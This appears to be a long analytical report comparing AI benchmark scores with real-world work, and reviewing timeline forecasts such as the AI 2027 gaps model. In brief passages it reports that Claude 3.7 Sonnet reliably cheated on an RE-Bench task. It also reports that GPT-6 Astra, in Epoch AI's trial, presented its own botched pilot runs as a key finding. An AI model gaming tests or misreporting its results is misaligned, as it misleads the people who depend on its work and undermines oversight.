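SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems, scores a solution by running tests on it. In a real project, maintainers also read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes much as they would in their normal work, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems and came from five AI systems, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

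The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistent reviewing by having the maintainers also review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each system's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a system with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

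Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests. Valid changes rarely failed the tests. Maintainers looked at failing changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of those problems.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the AI systems, which had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the flaws in the AI systems' work, so it doesn't treat the result as evidence of a basic limit on what they can do. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would have raised the baseline and lowered the AI systems' adjusted scores. On the other hand, the tasks were small, with human solutions changing only about 17 lines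 on average, and the maintainers didn't require the AI systems to write tests for their code.

### Professional and freelance work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, from September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The best system at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work matched or beat the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

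An 83% score doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could do 83% of these jobs. Each task comes with the necessary files and instructions, and the AI can't ask the client questions. When OpenAI's researchers removed some of the context from the prompts, GPT-5 did worse.

The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, is much harder. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). GPT-5 completed 1.7% successfully, although it had equalled or beaten the experts in about 39% of GDPval comparisons. Almost half of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and more than a third involved incomplete or malformed files.

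By early 2026 the record was about 4%, or roughly ten projects. An increase of four projects is too small to establish a growth rate, and these scores predate the much stronger systems that came out later in the year. The type of work also explains part of the difference between the two tests, because many of the freelance projects call for video, audio or 3D models.

### When human time predicts little

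On METR's software tasks, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for a much broader range of work. They started from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and kept those that GPT-4 estimated a language model could shorten by at least 10%. This gave them 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five of 41 language models answered each example, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

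They modelled the chance of success $p$ on a task with human time $T$ as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\delta R+\beta\log_{10}T$$

where $R$ is the model's release date, $\delta$ measures progress over time, and $\beta$ measures how much harder longer tasks are. They also estimated $\beta$ for METR's original data. The last column below gives the predicted success rate on tasks ten times as long as those on which a model succeeds 60% of the time:

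| Tasks | $\beta$ | Success on tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | −0.27 | 53% |
| Computing and mathematical occupations | −0.29 | 53% |
| METR's software tasks | −1.08 | 34% |

In about half of the occupational groups, including law and healthcare, task length had no statistically significant effect. Newer models also improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", as opposed to a "crashing wave" in which AI suddenly becomes able to do tasks of a certain length.

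Doubling times are misleading when the curve is flat. In this model, the length of task that AI can do at a fixed success rate doubles every $-\beta\log_{10}2/\delta$ years, so the closer $\beta$ is to zero, the shorter the doubling time for the same progress. Mertens and colleagues found a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, but with $\beta=-0.27$, the odds of success grew only about 1.4-fold a year. With METR's steeper slope, the same growth in the odds would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

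It is less clear why the curve is so flat. The workers estimated how long each task takes, and errors in those estimates would flatten the curve. But the median error would have to be 5.5-fold to explain the whole difference from METR's results, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. They think it may matter more that METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers. The format probably matters too, because each prompt contained all the information needed and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. The computing tasks supposedly take people about 20 hours on average, and it's hard to see how 700 words could replace 20 hours of programming. The flat curve is therefore better evidence about written answers than about whole projects.

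A month-long time horizon is a poor milestone for work of this kind, and extrapolating the failure rate makes more sense. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, a trend that would bring success rates on most of these tasks to between 88% and 97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace.

### Other domains and tasks that need judgement

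METR applied its method to other benchmarks in 2025. On science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, the leading systems had time horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, and these doubled every two to six months. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Software tasks were therefore not a complete outlier, but most of these benchmarks still had answers that a program could check.

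In one of the judgement tasks that METR added in November 2026, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another task, AI systems rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is probably for a competent attempt, and METR would probably use only a design better than that, which would explain the apparent contradiction with the first result. The improvement is notable, but two verbal grades aren't enough for a trend line. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

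Epoch AI tried something similar with its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements first, so the score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation. On every task, the models' work would still have needed revision or been unusable.

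For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave other models too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that only looked for a completed experiment and a report would have missed the mistake.

In November, Hong tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a small trial at one organisation, but the 17-point difference is a problem for anyone using the index to predict when AI will reach a workplace milestone.

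### Is the gap constant or widening?

If real-world ability follows the benchmark with a fixed delay, a forecaster can extrapolate the benchmark and add the delay. (Some forecasting models do roughly this, by converting the gap into extra months.) If real-world ability improves more slowly, the delay keeps growing. In this invented example, the odds of success on the benchmark quadruple every year. The odds on real work quadruple too in one case, and only double in the other:

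| Year | Benchmark | Real work, one year behind | Real work, improving half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% | 33% |
| 4 | 98% | 94% | 50% |

In the last column, the delay grows. Real work reaches 20% two years after the benchmark does, and 50% three years after. But a widening gap in percentage points is weak evidence of a growing delay, because the gap also widens at first in the column with a fixed delay, from 14 points to 30, before it narrows again.

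In the maintainers' study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score. METR considers this difference only suggestive, since the standard error is 5.5 points and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points when the analysis includes only systems that were the best at their release. The S-shape also weakens the evidence that acceptance is falling further behind. The five systems passed the tests on about 32% to 66% of the problems. Over that range, the gap would have grown by about seven points a year even if acceptance had trailed by a constant amount in log-odds, so the data are quite compatible with a fixed delay.

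Mertens and colleagues' results are better evidence of widening. The odds of success in their study grew 1.4-fold a year, whereas the doubling times from the first version of METR's benchmark, combined with the slope of −1.08, imply two- to threefold growth a year. But the two sets of tasks are very different, and noise in the workers' ratings could hide some of the progress.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to expect the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance to widen. Epoch AI cautions that the faster progress in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

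In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company data to argue that the gap between benchmark performance and real work is growing every month. He estimates that OpenAI's systems have 80% horizons 33 times shorter on the company's internal work than their benchmark results imply. He also gives a larger figure of 133 times, but this compares OpenAI's internal horizon with the benchmark frontier, so it partly reflects a difference between systems. The benchmark horizons are also converted from Epoch index scores rather than measured directly.

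Ratios of horizons can exaggerate the gap as well. If a system's real horizon is 33 times shorter than its benchmark horizon, a task that it should complete 80% of the time according to the benchmark would have a success rate of 44% with METR's slope, but 73% with the slope that Mertens and colleagues found. We can't tell whether a 33-fold gap is large or small in practice without knowing how quickly success falls with task length on the internal tasks.

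Scores on the more realistic tests have often risen quickly. On GDPval, the odds of a model equalling or beating an expert grew more than fivefold in the seven months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4. The odds rose more slowly on most of the benchmarks in the 2025 forecasting survey. In Epoch AI's trial, the best average score rose from 65% to 82% within a month, although GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor. Some of this progress may come from developers training on similar tasks, as with any prominent test.

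The evidence fits a roughly fixed delay fairly well for self-contained work with a clear end product, but there are too few measurements to tell whether it does for work that depends on judgement. Researchers could find out by giving old and new systems the same realistic tasks and having the same people mark the results. Epoch AI's trial could become such a test, but it has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Dropping tasks once AI can do them would keep the average score low even as AI took over more of the work, so researchers would need to keep those tasks in the average for the trend to be useful.

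## How do forecasts add time for abilities that benchmarks leave out?

If a benchmark covers only part of a job, a forecaster can estimate when AI will master the benchmark and then add time for the rest of the job. The most detailed attempt is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with AI 2027 in April 2025. It predicted when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. A company meets the forecast's definition if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 AI agents for each of its human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

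In the AI 2027 Timelines Forecast, the preferred model, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from a test of AI research engineering and adds months for each ability the test leaves out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put its own estimates into the same model.

### The starting point: RE-Bench

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine learning tasks written by METR, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best AI score, about 0.6, and it could make many attempts and keep the best.

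Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the tasks, one because AI could succeed at it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They called the benchmark saturated at an average score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could achieve. This use of "saturated" is unusual, since they expected scores to keep rising past 1.5. A logistic curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

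A system at that level would still be a long way from replacing an engineer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", meaning they give good feedback and rarely require work on several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

### The seven gaps

The model turns these differences into a series of milestones. Each milestone includes everything in the one before and adds a difficulty, so AI has to pass them in order. The forecasters estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of AI progress:

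| Gap | What AI must newly be able to do | Lifland (80% interval) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish well-specified projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests to check against | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
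| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

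The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland guessed that a system scoring 1.5 on RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours. He gave a range of 8 to 1,000 hours for the required horizon, which has a midpoint of about 90 hours on a logarithmic scale. Going from 2.5 to 90 hours takes about five doublings, which would take 15 months at three months each. The simulation, which also allows for doublings that speed up or slow down, gave a median of 18 months.

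The other estimates are much rougher. For engineering complexity, Lifland treated the larger codebase as a fourfold increase in code, or two doublings. That would take six months, but he halved it to three because the code could grow faster if nothing else about the task became harder.

For feedback loops, he first estimated that AI would need 1 to 18 months of progress to make up for losing its repeated, automatically scored attempts. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because losing them is only part of the difficulty of vague tasks, and then by 10 to 50%, because a system that had passed the earlier milestones would already have most of the necessary skills. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months, with a midpoint of 6. If the three ranges are independent 80% intervals, the answer should be about 0.7 to 27 months, with a midpoint of 4. The two-month difference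 between the midpoints hardly matters, but it indicates how precise these estimates are.

Jurkovic's median estimate of three months for the same gap is harder to defend, because his own calculations gave higher figures. One gave 6 to 12 months after allowing for overlap with earlier milestones. Another compared METR's messier tasks with its cleaner ones and found that AI was behind on the messier tasks by 7 months when they were long and 15 months when they were short. He described the three-month estimate as mostly intuitive, and thought that training on tasks with clear answers might carry over well to vaguer ones.

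### Why the medians don't simply add up

The gap estimates are skewed toward longer gaps. Lifland's 80% interval for the feedback gap includes values 5 months below his median and 39 months above it. When a forecaster adds up several gaps like this, the median of the total is usually larger than the sum of the medians, because one very long gap outweighs several short ones.

If two gaps are each equally likely to last 1, 6 or 36 months, each has a median of 6 months, and the medians add up to 12. But the nine possible totals are 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72 months, so their median is 37.

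This assumes that the gaps are independent. If both were always short, medium or long together, the only possible totals would be 2, 12 and 72, and the median would be 12. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a correlation of 0.7, which is between these two cases, reasoning that if one ability proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too. The medians of Lifland's gaps add up to 24.5 months, excluding the time horizon, which the model simulates separately. By a rough calculation, the median of their total is about 30 months.

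### From 2024 months to calendar dates

The model then allows for AI speeding up AI research. It splits progress equally between computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, and better algorithms, which it does. If *p* is the share of the total gap that AI has crossed, the overall pace relative to 2024 is

$$v(p)=\frac{1+m_0\,(m_1/m_0)^p}{2}$$

Here $m_0$ is the speedup in algorithmic progress when RE-Bench is saturated, with a midpoint of about 1.17, and $m_1$ is the speedup once a superhuman coder exists. Lifland put $m_1$ at 8.5 and Jurkovic at 5.5. A total gap of $G$ months at the 2024 pace then takes $G\int_0^1 dp/v(p)$ calendar months. Lifland's gap shrinks from 42.5 months to about 22, and Jurkovic's from 32.6 to about 19.

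Lifland's median date for saturation was early 2027, about 1.8 years away. Adding 22 months gives late 2028, and the full simulation gave December 2028. The match is partly luck, because the simulation includes effects this calculation ignores. For example, the simulation slows the growth of computing power from 2029 and subtracts about a month because companies have better systems internally than the ones they release.

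According to titotal, Lifland's median would have been four years later without the speed-up. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes a mistake in the formula that made the multiplier increase too quickly in the middle of the process. With the intended formula, Lifland's 42.5 months would take about 26 calendar months instead of 22.

### The simpler model

The team's other model, "time-horizon extension", extrapolates METR's 80% horizons. It adds a few months for cost and speed, but the forecaster has to account for other missing abilities by requiring a longer horizon.

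Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on a company's real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, mainly because those tasks leave out problems such as poor feedback and because METR's human times don't come from the best engineers. The increase is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months if horizons double every 4.5 months. In the gaps model, his estimates for everything except time horizon, cost and speed add up to 17.6 months. So if growth is exponential, the two models add about the same time for missing abilities.

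Forecasts that add extra doublings and forecasts that model the gaps differ more if growth is superexponential, because the extra doublings then take much less time while the gaps stay the same size. Lifland gave more weight to the gaps model because he thought modeling the gaps explicitly was useful.

| Forecast for a superhuman coder | April 2025 (80% interval) | May 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
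| Lifland, time-horizon extension | August 2027 (October 2025–2039) | February 2029 (April 2026–2052) |
| Lifland, benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025–after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026–2095) |
| Jurkovic, time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2033) | |
| Jurkovic, benchmarks and gaps | 2027 (2025–2044) | |
| FutureSearch, benchmarks and gaps | 2032 (2026–after 2050) | |

The May update was Lifland's alone. It moved his gaps forecast back by 15 months, although none of the changes he listed was to the gap estimates themselves. The largest, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added eight months. (The November 2029 median for the simpler model, mentioned earlier, includes further corrections.)

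All three forecasters also gave an overall date that accounted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. The medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, each later than the date from the forecaster's gaps model.

### Does the benchmark do any work in the model?

titotal read the code and found that the logistic curve for RE-Bench never enters the simulation. Each forecaster supplied a range of dates for saturation instead. The curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026, with a peak in 2025, before the curve's range even began.

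The AI 2027 team replied that it had published these ranges next to the curve and that forecasters should adjust a trend when they have reason to. Lifland, for instance, thought the curve left out too much uncertainty. The reply seems fair, but it means the saturation date is a judgement informed by a trend. The team accepted that its write-up hadn't made this fully clear.

The curve depends on the assumed ceiling of 2.0. METR had published a range for the highest achievable score on each task, and the midpoints of those ranges average 1.67 across all seven tasks. The five tasks in the model may allow higher scores, but 2.0 looks a little high.

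titotal also questioned why the model needed RE-Bench at all. METR's trend already provided a current horizon and doubling time, so starting at saturation meant guessing what both would be at some future date. The team "basically" agreed, blamed time pressure, and left RE-Bench out of the successor model.

The forecasters had shortened the doubling time at saturation to about three months, partly because growth might be superexponential by then. But the simulation used the shorter time even in runs where growth was supposed to be exponential. The team also conceded most of this criticism, though it said this made little difference to the results.

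### Are the gaps the right size?

FutureSearch accepted the structure of the model and roughly agreed about when AI would saturate RE-Bench. It even estimated a slightly smaller time-horizon gap than the others did. Schwarz, who leads its account of the forecast, explained that the disagreement was over what comes afterwards.

The biggest difference was over feedback loops. Developers train AI on work that people or programs can score, and FutureSearch doubted that longer horizons would reduce this dependence much. If a project takes a person six months, collecting examples or checking results could take about as long, so it's hard to see how developers could finish training an AI on such projects much sooner. FutureSearch also noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

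Lifland and Jurkovic accounted for engineering complexity by extrapolating from small codebases to large ones. FutureSearch thought very large code changes were qualitatively different and might need new training data. It also expected the price of a given ability to fall about tenfold a year, a slower decline than the others expected. It allowed nearly 15 months for unforeseen problems and considered communication between agents the most likely one.

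None of these arguments can show which estimates are right. titotal's main objection to the gap estimates was that nobody can validate them, because they are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed out that every milestone is measurable in principle, though they admitted that nobody had built benchmarks hard enough to measure them. More broadly, the team argued that the alternative to a model like this is intuition alone. Writing the guesses down at least lets people find the one they disagree with, as FutureSearch did.

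Critics objected more generally that people are bad at listing what a job requires, so crossing the known gaps tends to reveal new ones, as happened with chess. They also noted that the list has no gap for coming up with new ideas. One of the forecast's authors answered that a superhuman coder has little need for that ability, since the definition covers carrying out experiments and leaves people to choose them. The author took the chess comparison seriously but thought it had usually been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI nowhere near the goal.

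The model adds only a little time for unknown gaps. Its "other" category makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. If new gaps appear as regularly as the critics expect, even 20% is probably too little. Lifland wrote that rapid progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but that the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected.

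### What happened to RE-Bench

By the end of 2025, the best RE-Bench score was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The median forecast in the AI Digest's survey was 1.1. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, had expected faster progress, and they did worse on this question, relative to other forecasters, than on any other, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

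A logistic curve through 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 in November 2025 reaches 1.5 in mid-2026 if its ceiling is 2.0, or in November 2026 if its ceiling is 1.67. Both dates agree with the original fit, which did better here than Jurkovic's adjustment to it.

However, the 1.13 isn't quite comparable with the model's forecast, because it covers a different set of tasks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on five tasks, only three of which Lifland and Jurkovic used. Google left out two that need internet access and kept the two that Lifland and Jurkovic had dropped. One of the two they dropped was also one of the two tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro improved most, with roughly double the score of earlier Gemini models.

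Google treats RE-Bench as an early warning that AI could automate the work of its research teams. It concluded that the model's overall score was still substantially below the alert level. In Google's judgement, a system could therefore beat the human reference solution on average and still be far from automating research.

METR's own runs show a much sharper rise in early 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives the share of attempts that passed:

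| System | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

To pass, a system has to match the average score of people who had eight hours. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed almost every time, so this version of the test can hardly separate later systems. Its pass rate doesn't show whether it would have averaged 1.5, a much higher standard. Pass rates and scores can also look very different for the same system. Gemini 3 Pro passed in only 35% of the attempts METR ran, but Google gave it 16 attempts at each task and usually counted the best.

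### Which gaps have closed?

None of the seven has clearly closed, though AI has made progress on several.

The time horizon is the easiest to check. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 corresponds to an 80% horizon of around eight hours. The model's milestone of roughly 90 hours is then 3.5 doublings away, and at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it around the end of 2027.

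The gap may be wider, because the model measures horizons by how long top experts would take. The team estimated that METR's horizons are perhaps five times longer than horizons measured that way. The milestone would then be almost six doublings away, and AI would reach it in about August 2028.

There is some evidence of faster progress. In Anthropic's own tests in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Three tasks are too few to establish a time horizon, though, and Anthropic didn't think the model was close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

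AI agents have partly met the milestone for engineering complexity. They have written a large C compiler, but the milestone requires making big changes to an existing codebase without breaking what other people wrote.

The feedback gap looks far from closed, judging by maintainers' reviews of AI-written code and Epoch AI's trial of its own work. But METR's grades for AI-designed evaluations improved within a year. That fits Lifland's view that some of the gap would close while horizons were still growing, but it's too little evidence to tell whether his estimate of six months or FutureSearch's of 18 is more accurate.

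Nobody can properly measure the cost-and-speed gap yet, because the milestone concerns work that AI can't do reliably at any price. For METR's tasks, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI agents in early 2025 were already about five times as fast as people, and 5 to 10 times cheaper on average.

Even if the model was right, most of these gaps would still be open in December 2026. On Lifland's median path, AI saturates RE-Bench in early 2027 and crosses the time-horizon gap in early 2028, which is between the two dates from METR's current trend. On Jurkovic's path, AI crosses the time-horizon gap in spring 2027, which would require horizons to double about every six weeks from now on.

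Measured horizons have also fallen behind the simpler model, at least its faster runs. The AI Futures Project calculated that a typical run with a superhuman coder in March 2027 would reach an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three work weeks, by the end of 2026. Measured horizons were keeping up with that run at the start of the year. An eight-hour horizon is almost four doublings short of 120 hours, or about 14 months at the current pace.

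## What happens to the forecast if AI speeds up AI research?

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep having the same average effect. Progress should run ahead of the trend if AI has begun to do part of the research, and fall behind it if developers run short of money, chips or ideas. For example, if a milestone is 60 points away on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the frontier rises by 15 points a year, a straight line reaches it in four years. It would take about 2.2 years if the pace doubled with every 30 points gained, and about 8.7 years if the pace halved at the same interval.

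The gaps model behind AI 2027 accounted for AI speeding up AI research with a multiplier that its forecasters set by judgement. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) simulates the research process instead.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model's first milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. Ability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The simulation works roughly like this:

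1. Choose the time horizon an automated coder would need, and use METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that would take.
2. Estimate what share of coding tasks AI can do at the current level, and add its work to that of the human coders.
3. Combine this coding labour with the available computing power to find how many experiments the company can run.
4. Multiply by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running, to find how fast the software improves.
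5. Add the better software and any new chips to effective compute, and go back to step 2.

The model therefore uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much progress full coding automation requires, and the feedback loop to estimate how quickly that progress will happen. The loop starts slowly, because extra coders add little unless the company can also run more experiments. The forecasters also expect growth in computing power and human staff to slow. Once AI does all the coding, better research taste speeds up research further. The model treats a top researcher's taste as roughly four times as valuable as a median researcher's and extends that scale beyond the human range, where nobody can check it.

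The first forecasts put full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In the gaps model, speed-ups had nearly halved the remaining time. Kokotajlo's new median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029.

### METR's model with eight parameters

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa proposed a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa objected in particular to how much the larger model depended on time horizons. Changing only its parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

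Kwa's model leaves out time horizons and tracks $f$, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f}=v\,\ln\frac{CS}{E}$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, $L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute, and $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labour and compute contribute, and $v$ sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. People work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the whole workforce works on the remaining 10% and finishes them ten times as fast, which is why the formula divides $L$ by $1-f$, the share of tasks left to people.

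The effect on research output is much smaller, because labour is only one input and adding more of it has diminishing returns. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, $\alpha$ is about 0.21:

| Tasks AI can do | Effective human labour | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| 90% | × 10 | × 1.6 |
| 99% | × 100 | × 2.6 |

The exponent $\beta$ represents how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. At its midpoint of 0.65, research output has to grow about 2.8-fold a year to keep software efficiency growing fivefold a year, its assumed rate in January 2026. With Kwa's growth rates for staff and compute, research output grows only about 2.2-fold a year. Without more help from AI, software progress would therefore slow even before 2029, when he expects growth in staff and compute to fall.

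The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Extrapolating from the same midpoints, with no feedback and no slowdown, gives autumn 2031. The dates are close because, in this model, the speedup from AI's help roughly cancels the slowdown from shortages.

Kwa's model is meant to be conservative. It assumes that AI never automates research completely, that progress on the automated tasks can't make up for slow progress on the rest, and that ability doesn't grow superexponentially. In most simulations, research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But he spent only about 15 hours on the work and describes the inputs as educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research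 before 2025.

### From time horizons to uplift

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in April. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's new task set and newly tested systems had led them to expect time horizons to double faster. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. His median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved to mid-2028.

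By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to rely less on time horizons, because it wasn't clear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one based on coding uplift and one based on revenue.

An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, so the group extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a five-month doubling time for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If the true uplift in August was only 1.2, the same calculation gives a date about a year later.

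Anthropic's staff surveys suggested much faster growth, with the productivity multiplier rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 doubled every two months. Kokotajlo used lower figures partly because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold uplift to mean that AI is as useful as having all technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its author considered an uplift that large very unlikely.

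The revenue method starts from a past trend in which the leading company's revenue grew about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. The forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, then used the trend to work back to the ability required. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him about the same date. But he had guessed some of the inputs to each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

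The August version also corrected some double counting. The group had treated current progress as the work of people alone and then added the speed-up from AI, which made its forecasts too early. Overall, the dates changed little. Kokotajlo still had the earliest forecast of the three, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. This roughly means an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it.

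### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence on the speed-up came in November, from METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

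The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows its annual rise going from about 15 points before October 2025 to about 29 afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier figures, which would make the acceleration look too large, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

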